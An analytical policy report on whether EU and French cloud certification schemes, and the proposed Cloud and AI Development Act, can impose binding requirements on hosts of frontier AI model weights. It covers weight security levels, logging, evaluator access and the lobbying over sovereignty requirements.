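# Can cloud certification schemes impose binding safety requirements on the hosting of frontier AI models?

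## What a cloud certificate does, and what hosting a frontier model would require of it

Cloud certification establishes that a cloud service meets a published list of requirements. An outside body checks the service against the list and, if it passes, issues a certificate that customers and governments can rely on without inspecting the data centre themselves. A certification scheme consists of the list and the rules on who checks services, who issues certificates and who can withdraw them. Most schemes concern security, and some also concern independence from foreign control.

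Cloud data centres now hold frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the part most worth stealing, because whoever copies them can run the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. The developer is the company that trains a model and controls its release, and the host is the company that runs the data centre that holds the weights. Sometimes one company is both. A government that wants hosts to guard weights, keep usable logs and let outside testers in might try to write those duties into a certificate. Whether that would work depends a good deal on what happens to a certificate between application and expiry.

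### The life of a certificate

European rules spell out every stage. The Cybersecurity Act (European Union, 2025, consolidated text) sets the general framework, and individual schemes fill in the detail. For cloud services, that scheme is *EUCS* (2020), a draft by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would repeal and replace the Act.

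The Act sets ten security objectives, among them protecting stored data from unauthorised access and recording who used which data or functions, and when. A scheme turns these into specific requirements and may offer up to three assurance levels, which differ in the kind of attacker assumed and in how thorough the assessment is. At "basic", a review of documents can suffice, and a scheme may let the host assess itself. At "substantial", the assumed attackers have limited skills and resources, and the assessor must test that the security functions work. At "high", the assumed attacks are state-of-the-art and carried out by people with "significant skills and resources", and the assessment adds penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in.

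The host then applies to an assessor and signs a contract with it. The assessor must be independent of the host and accredited by a national body. Accreditation lasts at most five years. According to ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), an assessor may do the testing, issue the certificates, or both. At level "high", a national authority issues certificates itself, approves each one, or delegates the task to an assessor.

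Under the draft cloud scheme, the host gives the assessor its policies, its design documents and records showing that staff follow the policies as evidence. The host may insist that confidential papers stay on its premises. The assessor may interview any employee whose evidence it needs, and can test systems directly or watch an employee operate them. The host must also provide a list, important for AI hosting, of its "complementary customer controls", the security measures that work only if the customer does its share.

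A reviewer who took no part in the evaluation then goes through the reports, and the assessor issues a certificate for a fixed period. As surveillance, the assessor must repeat part of the assessment at least once a year, and it must repeat all of it before renewal. The host must report major changes to the service and any security incident that it notifies to regulators. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC/TS 18072:2025* (2025), a European specification for cloud assessors, has much the same cycle of initial, surveillance and recertification evaluations, with special evaluations in between. ENISA's draft also requires each national authority to re-examine, at the host's expense, at least 5% of the services that passed an assessment in the previous year. At that minimum rate, most certified hosts would deal only with an assessor under contract to them in a given year.

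Withdrawal is the last stage, and the rules on it are uneven. A national authority can enter a certificate holder's premises, order it to stop an infringement and impose penalties, which each member state sets. But the authority's express power to withdraw certificates covers only those that a public authority issued or that are at level "high". For other certificates, the European Union's Act leaves the consequences of non-compliance largely to the individual scheme.

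### Voluntary or necessary, security or sovereignty

Certification under the Act is voluntary unless EU or national law provides otherwise, so a host that dislikes a requirement can let its certificate lapse and keep trading. Losing the certificate hurts the host only if a law forbids the service without it, a licence makes it a condition of holding certain chips or data, or a customer requires it by contract. The Commission has a standing duty to consider which schemes EU law should make mandatory.

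Another law can also take a halfway position by accepting the certificate as evidence of compliance with its own rules (a presumption of conformity). The host then benefits from holding a certificate, but may remain free to prove compliance some other way. A certificate can also be separate from permission to operate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP, the US federal cloud programme, adopted the word "certification" to distinguish its own approval from the authorisation to operate that a federal agency grants.

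A second distinction is between security and sovereignty requirements. Security requirements are meant to keep out people who have no right to the data. Sovereignty requirements deal with people who may have a legal right to the data, or a legal power to cut off the service, under another state's law, so they cover ownership, location, staff and applicable law. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after its authorities had met limits on obtaining data that American cloud companies stored abroad. A host can meet one kind of requirement without meeting the other, since a well-secured host can still receive a court order from its parent company's home country and a locally owned host can have weak passwords. The ten objectives in the Cybersecurity Act all concern security, and none mentions ownership or foreign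 law.

### A terabyte in a European data centre

Suppose a developer stores 1 terabyte of model weights with a cloud host in an EU country and serves the model from there to a public authority, whose staff use it to summarise case files. The size is realistic, since the US research organisation RAND (2024) put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. Five parties are involved in this arrangement.

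| Party | Owns | Operates | Uses | Inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Building, machines, network | Physical security, hardware, network | Nothing of the model | Its own equipment |
| Developer | Weights and serving software | The model service, user accounts, access rights | The host's machines | Its own systems and logs |
| Public authority | Its case files | Its own office systems | The model, by sending queries | Whatever its contract allows |
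| Assessor | Nothing here | Nothing here | Nothing here | The host's controls, records and staff |
| Outside evaluator | Nothing here | Its own tests | The model, for testing | The model, as far as the developer or a law admits it |

The authority is the developer's customer, and the developer is the host's, so the authority may have no contract with the host. If the authority wants a certified host, it has to require the developer to use one in their contract.

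Security duties divide along the same lines. According to Heim and colleagues, hosts are usually responsible for the premises, the hardware and the network, while customers are responsible for their own data, their employees and the permissions they grant. A certificate for the host therefore covers only part of the protection of the weights. If one of the developer's researchers keeps a second copy on a laptop, a thief can steal the weights even though the host meets every requirement. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that developers' staff sometimes still kept weights on laptops.

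### Three obligations, written so that someone can check them

To be useful to an assessor, a requirement has to name things the assessor can find present or absent. No host could fail a requirement to take "appropriate measures to protect AI models", because it doesn't name any.

For weight security, that means preventing anyone from stealing the weights or tampering with them. In the example, the host could have to show that the weights exist only on machines in a written inventory, that a key management system holds the encryption keys, that no single administrator can export the files, and that a hired team tried to get them out and failed. The host could also have to limit the rate of outgoing data. Transferring a terabyte takes about thirteen minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about three months over a connection that hardware restricts to 1 megabit per second. Some of the experts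 RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

The logging obligation must specify which events to record, how long to keep the records, and who may see them. The Cybersecurity Act's objectives partly settle the first by calling for a record of access and use, but they leave the other two open. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) goes further, but only for records of foreign customers' identities. It would require hosts to verify those identities, keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and restrict access to employees with a need to know. These records would not show who opened the model weights, and the rule was still only a proposal in March 2025.

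In the example, a workable clause might require the host to record every administrator session on the machines holding the weights, every entry to the room, and the volume of data leaving each machine. It might also require the host to keep these records for two years and produce them for the national authority within five working days (both figures are illustrative). The developer would have to record each time its own staff or software read the weight files, and keep the queries. Keeping queries for a long time would help an investigator, but because they contain the public authority's case files, it would also create a second store of sensitive data to protect.

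Evaluation access can mean three different things. With query access, a tester sends the model questions and studies the answers, perhaps on a version without the usual safety filters. With access to the weights, the tester can also retrain the model or examine its internal workings. Access to internal records covers training documents, earlier test results and incident reports. A clause should specify which kind of access it requires, because otherwise the developer can choose the least burdensome. It should also name who must provide the access, because the developer controls nearly everything an evaluator would want. The host can promise only to give admitted evaluators a secure environment and not to obstruct their work. The assessor's right of access to the host's records and staff does not replace evaluation access, because it covers the host's controls but not the model.

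The obligations can also conflict. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights cannot be secure unless the developer limits the number of people who can access them to the low tens, and every evaluator with a copy of the weights adds to that number. An evaluator who works inside the host's data centre, through an interface that prevents copying, weakens security less but cannot test as much.

### Which attacker must the weights withstand?

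Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND defined five security levels, each by the attacker a system must be able to withstand, and most discussion of model weights has since used these terms.

| Level | Attacker to withstand | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, logging of all sensitive interactions |
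| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers |

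The researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated with a panel of experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They generally assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attacker could realistically carry out the attack it stops. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3. The levels cover only theft and leave tampering to other standards.

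The scale is useful for certification because it shows how loose the existing language is. The EU's phrase "significant skills and resources" fits both a criminal syndicate at SL3 and a major intelligence service at SL5, which costs far more to defend against. RAND also listed compliance with FedRAMP's "High" standard as one of many measures for SL4, which suggests that a general cloud certificate leaves much of the work undone. But RAND stated that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some considered the SL3 measures enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Assessors cannot certify that a system would resist an attacker while experts disagree about what that requires.

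In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", though an industry task force has since set out to make it achievable. Thiergart, who co-leads that task force, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well behind. This is one informed person's impression and is now a year and a half old, but if it was right, a certificate requiring SL4 at that time would have excluded nearly every frontier developer.

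### The host as a deputy of the regulator

The fullest case for placing duties on hosts, even though developers make the models, is still the one Heim and colleagues made in 2024. A 2023 US executive order on AI was then in force and seemed likely to lead to more rules. Training a frontier model, or serving one to many users, takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can supply. Chips are also physical objects, so they are easier to count and withhold than ideas or data. A regulator with limited staff could therefore place duties on a small number of hosts, much as banking regulators make banks identify customers and report suspicious payments.

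The paper proposes that the host protect the models, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by cutting off computing power. Record keeping is the easiest of these roles. Hosts already collect data on billing, power consumption and network traffic, which is probably enough to distinguish training a large model from serving one and to estimate the amount of computation. In the example, the host could tell that its customer was running a large AI service and roughly how busy it was.

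The host could not tell which model the terabyte contained, or whether anyone had tested it. To confirm that a particular evaluation took place, it would have to see the customer's code or data, and hosts do not look at those without permission unless they must do so to keep the machines running or the law compels them. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data even from the operator of the machine, might one day let a developer prove that it ran a given test without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully validated it for that purpose. The same lack of visibility limits enforcement, because a host can close an account at once but cannot block one particular model without looking inside the account. Either action would stop the service of the public authority in the example.

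Better technology would not fix every weakness. Heim and colleagues judged ordinary host security, combined with good practice by the customer, adequate against opportunists but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed groups. Many developers run their own data centres or have close financial ties to their host, so both benefit from a false report. A country with strict rules may also lose business to one with lax rules. Heim and colleagues respond that hosts need regulating too, through spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences. A certificate could be one way to regulate hosts, if it can be made binding.

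### Five tests of binding force

A requirement binds a host when the host would lose something it needs by ignoring it. Each of the following tests covers a different way a host could avoid the requirement, so passing four of them does not make up for failing one.

1. Is there a legal condition? Some law, licence or contract must make the certificate necessary for something the host wants to do. If the public authority's contract with the developer is silent on certification, the host can drop its certificate and keep the customer.

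2. Does the scope fit? A certificate covers the service it names. The host may hold one for its ordinary storage service while the weights sit on a separate cluster of AI chips, and the duty may in any case belong to the developer, whom the host's assessor never visits.

3. Is the requirement checkable? Two competent assessors looking at the same evidence should reach the same verdict. Where the text calls for "adequate" logs, with no events or retention period, the host supplies the definition and then meets it.

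4. Can the assessor fail the host? It needs access to the evidence, the skill to judge it, and enough independence to lose a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside audits of AI companies, notes that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Its remedies include public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client. An assessor that has never tested defences against a state-level attacker will also struggle to fail anyone at SL4, however independent it is.

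5. Is there a sanction, and does anyone use it? A power of withdrawal deters a host only if the host expects an authority to exercise it. In the example, withdrawal could force a public body to move its case-file service at short notice, so officials will have reasons to grant another extension. The evidence to look for here is a record of certificates refused, suspended or withdrawn, which a statute book does not contain.

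## The EU cloud certification scheme: sovereignty requirements written in and taken out

The Cybersecurity Act became law in 2019, and on 9 December that year the Commission asked ENISA for a cloud certification scheme. Seven years later, that scheme, EUCS, is still a draft. Eckhardt and Hoffmann (2025), in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*, blame the delay mainly on a dispute over whether a security certificate should also exclude hosts subject to foreign law. These sovereignty requirements could have prevented American cloud companies from getting the top certificate. The dispute also held up rules on logs, encryption keys and administrators, which even opponents of the sovereignty requirements wanted the Commission to adopt.

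### Three drafts

ENISA's first public draft, in December 2020, kept to the Act's three assurance levels. It covered every kind of cloud service, from rented machines to finished applications, with certificates valid for three years. ENISA stated that the scheme should not restrict where a host keeps data or which country's law applies. A host only had to disclose both and, at level "high", document where its support services came from.

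The May 2023 draft went much further. ENISA split the "high" level into two grades, CS-EL3 and CS-EL4, and the upper one became known as "High+". CS-EL4 was for data whose exposure would probably harm public order, public safety, human life or health, or the protection of intellectual property. Model weights fit the intellectual property criterion well, though nothing suggests that ENISA had them in mind. The draft put its strictest requirements in a new annex, which ENISA deleted in March 2024.

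| | December 2020 | May 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | Basic, substantial, high | Basic, substantial, and two grades of high | Basic, substantial, high |
| Data location | Host discloses it | CS-EL3: host offers at least one EU-only option. CS-EL4: EU only, with narrow exceptions | Host discloses it |
| Headquarters and control | No rule | CS-EL4: head office and global headquarters in the EU, no effective control from outside | No rule |
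| Law of the contract | Host discloses it | Law and courts of EU member states, at every grade | As in May 2023 |
| Requests from foreign investigators | No rule | CS-EL3: host promises customers to consider only requests under EU or national law. CS-EL4: it must also have measures that ensure this | No rule |

"Effective control", a term from EU merger law, means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company through shares, contracts or other means. The draft also ruled out "negative" control, so a European host could have lost its eligibility if an American minority shareholder held a veto.

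Suppose the host in the running example belongs to an American parent. Under the 2020 draft, it could have earned the top certificate by disclosing where the weights were and which law applied. Under the 2023 draft, it could still have reached CS-EL3 by offering an EU-only option, supervising staff outside the EU, and promising in its contracts to ignore American investigators. That promise would not have released the parent from an American court order, so CS-EL4 added the rule on control, which this host would have failed wherever its data centres were.

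ENISA narrowed the sovereignty requirements before it dropped them. According to National Law Review's *Fewer Clouds on … Cloud* (2023), a leaked draft of August 2023 limited mandatory data localisation to the top tier. Skadden's *Latest Draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme* (2023) describes a draft from late that year that still had four tiers. The text of 22 March 2024 then removed the top tier. According to R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score*, a host seeking level "high" would instead make an attestation for its assessor to verify. National authorities met on 15 April 2024 to settle the text, but adoption was delayed again. A year later, Eckhardt and Hoffmann reported behind-the-scenes talks about restoring the strict requirements, with little prospect of success.

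Removing the sovereignty requirements reduced security less than the argument over them might suggest. In the ENISA text of May 2023, CS-EL3 and CS-EL4 differ in how they treat foreign law, so dropping CS-EL4 did not make theft easier. The annex did contain one useful logging requirement, which obliged hosts to record, monitor and archive all maintenance work on components of the service. According to Eckhardt and Hoffmann, only the annex's clause on contract law was kept.

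### SecNumCloud, the French original

France already ran a national version of the strict tier through SecNumCloud, the cloud qualification of its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. ENISA lists SecNumCloud and Germany's C5 catalogue among the main sources of the European scheme. Eurosmart, a digital security trade association, compares both with the March 2024 draft in *EUCS European Cybersecurity certification scheme for Cloud Services* (2025). SecNumCloud has a chapter on protection against laws from outside the EU, whereas C5 mostly calls for information from the host about jurisdiction and locations.

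Version 3.2 of France's SecNumCloud, from 2022, requires the host to have its registered office, central administration or main establishment in the EU. It also limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% of the capital or voting rights individually and 39% collectively.

Public-sector rules make this voluntary qualification necessary for some customers. Under Article 31 of the French law of 21 May 2024 on securing and regulating the digital space, the state and its agencies must make sure that any private cloud hosting their particularly sensitive data protects it against access by non-EU authorities. The law defines sensitivity in nearly the same words as CS-EL4 and leaves the detailed criteria to a decree. In a May 2023 circular, the government had already told ministries to use SecNumCloud, or a European equivalent, for such data.

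If the public authority in the example were French and its case files held medical details, it would need a host of this kind. The duty arises from the sensitivity of the files, so the model weights would be protected only because they are stored on the same service. A developer that also served the model to private companies could keep a second copy of the weights with any host it chose.

In December 2025 ANSSI qualified a service from S3NS, which is controlled by the French defence group Thales and runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. A service can therefore use American technology and still qualify, provided that a European company owns and operates it. This arrangement protects fairly well against foreign orders to hand over data, because Google does not hold the data. It protects less well against a cut-off, because the operator still depends on Google for updates. It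 also does little about software flaws, which a thief could exploit whoever owned the operator.

France had its own certification scheme to protect when it fought for the strict tier. Under the Cybersecurity Act, national schemes lose their effect once an EU scheme covers the same services, except where national security is at stake. Certificates already issued stay valid until they expire. An EU scheme without protection against foreign law could therefore have ended the French scheme, which included that protection.

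### Who asked for what

France, Italy and Spain were the main governments in favour of the sovereignty requirements. Inside Privacy's *Implications of the EU Cybersecurity Scheme for Cloud Services* reports that Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands opposed them, arguing that the location of a company's headquarters was a political matter that did not belong in a cybersecurity certificate. They wanted the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, to discuss the matter.

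Much of the documented business opposition came from European customers of American cloud providers. In November 2023, the European Banking Federation's *Joint Statement on EUCS* (2023) called for removing the sovereignty requirements and limiting the scheme to technical matters. It argued that the EU's own cloud market probably could not meet demand in quantity or quality, which would leave financial firms vulnerable. It also complained that ENISA had consulted the public only once, before the requirements existed, and had never officially published the later changes. ENISA's own version history supports this complaint, as it lists 26 versions up to May 2023 and marks only one, from December 2020, as a public release.

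AFME, a lobby for banks and other firms in financial markets, welcomed the deletion of the sovereignty requirements in April 2024. In *European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS)* (2024), AFME warned that the requirements could have greatly reduced its members' choice of supplier, especially if another law later made the scheme compulsory. It also argued that the remaining clause on EU contract law should apply only to customers based in the EU, because a bank from elsewhere that bought cloud services for its whole group would otherwise end up with a contract under two legal systems. On 31 May 2024, European stock exchanges, clearing houses and securities depositories also welcomed the deletion in FESE's *Joint Associations' Letter* (2024) and asked for the scheme to be adopted quickly.

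The American cloud companies had the most at stake. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 65% of the EU market, according to figures cited by Eckhardt and Hoffmann. Reuters' *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity certification scheme, document shows* (2024) reported that the new draft might make it easier for all three to bid for EU contracts. A fuller version of the story in VnExpress said that an earlier draft would have required such companies to form a joint venture with an EU-based partner to qualify. National Law Review described the major cloud providers as "unkeen".

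European suppliers wanted the tier kept. In a joint statement of 10 April 2024, a group of European cloud providers and users asked for harmonised requirements at the highest level to protect the most sensitive data against unlawful access, and opposed replacing them with a company's own attestation. The European aerospace and defence industry made a similar case that June in ASD's *Considerations on the European Union Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services*. Eurosmart was still asking for "High+" in May 2025, arguing that the March 2024 draft contained no clear protection against foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act. Both camps had commercial reasons for their position, since a rule that shuts out the market leaders would benefit their smaller competitors.

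Documenting who lobbied is much easier than showing whose lobbying worked. The best evidence of influence concerns governments. Euronews (2024) reported that the March 2024 draft built on suggestions from Belgium, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, and aimed to break a deadlock. Eckhardt and Hoffmann likewise attribute the change to long discussions and interventions, including by member state governments. Governments also had formal power, because their representatives vote in a committee that can stop the Commission from adopting a scheme by rejecting it.

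The evidence that companies influenced the change is mostly timing. The banks asked for the sovereignty requirements to be deleted in November 2023 and got this four months later, but three governments with votes were asking for the same thing. The banks' arguments may have reached the Commission through those governments, as lobbying often does. Ireland also hosts the European headquarters of Google and Microsoft, but this shows only a shared interest. AFME and its allies did not get everything they wanted, since the March 2024 draft kept the clause on EU contract law and the scheme was not adopted swiftly.

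### Did the Act allow it?

Lobbying and a serious legal objection both help explain the deletion. The French government's *French non-paper on EUCS addressed to the CLS* (2024), an informal paper of 11 April for the Council's lawyers, reports that the Commission had explained its position to member states in March. The Commission's legal service considered that the Cybersecurity Act did not cover the risk of foreign authorities obtaining data through laws that reach beyond their borders, so member states could set their own requirements against that risk as long as they respected the rest of EU law.

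The objection is that sovereignty requirements exceed the Commission's power. The Commission adopts a certification scheme as an implementing act, which can fill in the details of a law but cannot add a new purpose to it. The Act's purpose is to protect systems, data and users against cyber threats. An American court order to produce a file is not an attack on a system, and a shareholder's nationality is not a property of the certified service. One would also expect a legislature to decide openly whether to bar companies with most of the market from the top tier.

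France responded with questions about the Act, which defines a cyber threat broadly, as any circumstance, event or action that could harm systems or their users. The Act's security objectives include protecting data against "unauthorised" access, without specifying whose authorisation counts. An order that is lawful under US law may authorise access that EU law forbids. France also pointed to the rule that ends national schemes once an EU scheme covers the same services. If that rule meant full harmonisation, member states might lose their own protections without getting any at EU level. France wanted written confirmation that it could keep a national scheme limited to location and ownership, and could require it on top of the EU certificate for sensitive data.

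The legal service probably had the stronger argument about the text, since none of the Act's ten security objectives mentions ownership or foreign law. But member states received its view only in March 2024, when the new draft appeared, after about three years of negotiation over these requirements. The timing is equally consistent with a legal problem forcing a political change and with a legal argument being used to justify one, and nothing on record settles which happened.

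### What the technical rules would do for the weights

ENISA's May 2023 draft sets out separate technical requirements for each assurance level, though some of the wording may since have changed. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a specification, *Three-level approach for a set of cybersecurity requirements for cloud services* (2024), which Eurosmart describes as the scheme's intended technical basis. The draft's clauses on logging, keys and administrator access don't mention AI, but several would protect a frontier model's weights because they protect whatever a customer stores.

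The rules on administrators are the strongest. At level "high", the host may grant special access rights only for a limited time and as a task requires. It must log how people use those rights and automatically scan the logs for misuse. The host must get the customer's consent before any employee accesses the customer's data in readable form, and must enforce this requirement by technical means. It must also tell the customer the cause, time, duration, type and scope of the access. An employee who has not passed a personnel assessment can work only under a supervisor who approves or refuses each action in real time, through a connection that keeps information from reaching the employee's device.

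Those rules would obstruct an insider who wanted to copy the weights, but they have two gaps. A standing permission in the contract counts as consent, so a developer that signs the host's usual terms may have agreed in advance. An employee who has passed the assessment also needs no supervision, which falls short of the multi-person approval that RAND lists among its SL3 measures.

The draft's rules on key management are patchier. The host must encrypt data in storage and in transit over public networks, and it must keep the key management system separate from the software that uses the keys. At level "substantial", only the customer may know the keys to its sensitive data, apart from agreed exceptions. That would suit a developer, since the host's staff would have only encrypted files. Level "high" omits this rule, probably by mistake, because it still calls for a procedure for "any exceptions"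 without stating a rule to which they would apply. Encryption in storage also doesn't protect the weights while the model runs, because they normally sit unencrypted in the memory of the AI chips. The draft's encryption clauses cover only data in storage and in transit.

The draft requires hosts to keep logs secure but lets each host define, in its own policy, which events are relevant and how long to retain the logs. The host must protect logs against alteration, restrict who can reach them, monitor them automatically for signs of an incident, and keep the logging system running when a component fails. Each access must be traceable to a particular customer, and logs must be deleted once they have served their purpose. An assessor could fail a host that had no retention period, but would struggle to fail one that chose thirty days. ENISA could have set a number here, as it did for other duties.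 A host has 48 hours to update or withdraw special access rights when an employee changes roles, it must review all access rights every six months at level "high", and it must scan for known vulnerabilities every month.

Customers can check on the host themselves in some ways. They can retrieve their own logs through a software interface, do forensic analysis of their use of the service and, at level "high", ask for the results of recovery tests. In the example, these rights belong to the developer, and the public authority would see the logs only if its own contract provided for it. The clauses on logging, keys and access give no role to an outside evaluator of the model.

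The definitions create a further difficulty. Many of the protections apply to "customer data", meaning data that a customer puts into the service and controls. When a developer uploads weights to another company's cloud, the weights are customer data, and the rules on consent and storage cover them. When the host and the developer are the same company, no customer has uploaded the weights, so they look like the provider's own data. The consent rule would then protect the public authority's case files but not the model that processes them. The general rules on administrators and penetration testing would still apply.

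The same thing would happen if a separate developer obtained a certificate for its model service, which it could do because the scheme also covers finished applications. The assessor could then rely on the host's existing certificate for the underlying machines, provided it was of at least the same grade. Combining certificates in this way would bring the developer's own administrators and systems into an assessment. It would also have put CS-EL4 out of reach of an American developer, even if its host were European.

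"Extension profiles" could fill these gaps. ENISA's draft allows these sets of extra requirements for a particular kind of service, modelled on the protection profiles in the EU's scheme for IT products (EUCC). A profile for AI hosting could treat model weights as protected data regardless of who owns them, specify which events to log and how long to keep the logs, and cap the rate at which data leaves the machines.

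### The 2026 revision

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the January proposal to replace the Act, lists the "stalled implementation" of certification as one of four problems to solve. The proposal sets a default of twelve months for developing a scheme, which looks ambitious compared with seven years for EUCS. Certification would remain voluntary but would be used more often to show compliance with other EU laws. The proposal also provides for certificates covering an organisation's security as a whole, mainly to help companies comply with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors. Such a certificate might cover a developer's offices and laptops, which a cloud certificate for the host cannot.

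Certification would stay technical. A separate part of the same regulation, on supply chain security, would address concerns about a supplier's home country. Under that part, the Commission or at least three member states could request an EU-wide risk assessment to identify critical digital assets and the threats to them. The EU could then restrict high-risk suppliers, and mobile network operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from their key assets.

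The proposal was still under negotiation at the end of November 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, reported that member states had dropped the mechanism for naming risky countries because they feared Chinese trade retaliation. Individual suppliers such as Huawei could still face restrictions. The political question that was removed from certification in 2024 has therefore run into difficulty in this proposal too, this time over China.

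The supply-chain rules do little about American court orders to cloud companies, because they mainly cover equipment from countries that worry European governments for other reasons. The Commission proposes to address those orders in the Cloud and AI Development Act, which has its own four sovereignty levels.

### EUCS under the five tests

EUCS cannot be a legal condition of hosting today because nobody issues EUCS certificates. If the Commission adopted the March 2024 draft, the condition could follow fairly quickly. NIS2 allows member states to require "essential" entities, which include public administrations, to use only certified cloud services. The Commission can impose the same duty on whole categories of entity where it finds their security inadequate. A German bill of July 2024 would have let the interior ministry impose it by order. ECIPE's *Building Resilience?* points out that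 tenders could have the same effect without any such law. However, all these routes work through the customer. They could oblige the public authority in the example to insist on a certified service, but a developer with no such customers could keep the same weights on an uncertified one.

Because of its scope, the draft protects model weights reasonably well when a developer rents hosting from a separate company, but rather poorly when the developer hosts them itself. It does not cover evaluation access.

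The most contentious requirement, that a company have its global headquarters in the EU, is among the easiest to check because the location is a matter of record. SecNumCloud's 24% and 39% ownership limits can usually be checked against a share register. "Effective control" takes more judgment, but competition authorities have long experience assessing it. Two assessors would also have a fair chance of reaching the same verdict on the access rules, which set deadlines and name specific steps, but not on the logging rules, which don't specify which events to log or how long to keep the records.

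In the May 2023 draft, ENISA noted that assessors usually lack the legal and financial skills to judge foreign control, so it gave that task to a government authority and left the assessor to confirm that a positive result existed. This would have made the ownership rule harder to soften, since the host does not choose or pay the authority. The March 2024 draft relies more on assessors for technical work. As quoted by Eurosmart, it requires assessors at level "high" to have expertise in penetration testing but no specific accreditation for it. Under the May 2023 draft, assessors also examine one another, and an assessor fails only if it both misses the requirements and offers no acceptable plan to meet them.

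The scheme has never issued a certificate, so it has no record of withdrawing one as a sanction. The history of the drafts gives some indication of what to expect. Governments and the Commission removed a rule that would have kept the largest suppliers out of the top tier, at a time when no customer yet depended on a certificate. Withdrawing a certificate from those suppliers once customers depended on it would be harder than keeping that rule.

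## The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act: four sovereignty levels applied to a model host

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed a separate regulation to revive the sovereignty requirements dropped from the EU cloud certification scheme in 2024. The *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would grade cloud services by their independence from foreign states and, with some exceptions, require public bodies to use graded ones. It also covers data centre permits and AI research, but Title IV, on "autonomy", is the part that matters for model hosts. The Commission argues that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, that foreign laws can apply to the data they hold, and that a foreign government could interrupt their services. It now says openly that certification under the Cybersecurity Act is not suited to these concerns.

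The proposal calls its four grades Union assurance levels. They mainly grade ownership, location and staffing, and a security certificate is one of many criteria. They are easy to confuse with the levels "basic", "substantial" and "high", which grade security.

### What each level requires

Annex II sets out the criteria, and Annex III lists the evidence an auditor should request. The table summarises the main differences in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

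| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks first | The host itself | An auditor | An auditor | An auditor |
| Foreign control of the host | Allowed | Allowed, with measures against foreign access and disruption | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the home country | Barred |
| Staff | No general location rule | In the EU; citizenship if the customer needs it | EU citizens, in the EU | EU citizens, in the EU |
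| Customer data | In the EU, unless the public customer explicitly requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data in the EU, without exception |
| Foreign software | No general rule | Remote interference blocked, code audits, migration plan | As level 2 | No foreign control over its development |
| Security certificate | None; host shows "state-of-the-art" standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |

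The levels are cumulative, so a host that fails a level 2 criterion cannot reach level 3 or 4.

For level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country whose data protection it has already accepted as adequate. The country must also open its market to European providers and have no means of forcing a host to hand over data in conflict with EU rules, cut off a service or enforce sanctions that EU law does not accept. The United States would struggle to qualify while the CLOUD Act and US export controls remain in force. Without approval, American-owned hosts could not rise above level 2.

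Level 4 could also exclude American models. It requires that no foreign entity control the design, maintenance or evolution of the service's software. If a model counts as software, a European host could not offer an American developer's model at level 4, even if it ran the model on its own machines with its own staff.

Within a year of the law's entry into force, and every two years after that, member states would identify public activities that help preserve "public order" and assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. Other public bodies would use level 1 services. According to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, the Commission assumes that about 70% of public workloads would sit at level 1, which the large American companies can broadly meet from their European data centres. An authority that had to change services would have at most 12 months to do so.

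### From self-assessment to revocation

At level 1, the host assesses itself and publishes a statement of conformity. A large host must also send the statement and its evidence to a national authority for recognition. A small or medium-sized host gets recognition throughout the EU automatically, so a start-up that rents out AI chips could serve a public authority before any official had reviewed its self-assessment.

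For the higher levels, the host chooses and pays an auditor. The auditor must not sell the host related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, or charge a fee that depends on the result. It also must not have audited the same host under the Act in the previous ten years, although it may carry out the annual reviews of its own audit. Unlike the Cybersecurity Act, the proposal does not require the auditor to be accredited by a national body. "Proven expertise" is enough, at least until the Commission adopts more detailed rules.

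If the auditor gives a positive opinion, the host sends the opinion and all the evidence to the authority in the country of its main establishment. That authority has 60 days to assess the file, and the other member states then have 60 days to object. If the authority wants to go ahead despite an objection, the objecting state can take the dispute to the Commission, which makes a binding decision. Once granted, recognition applies throughout the EU.

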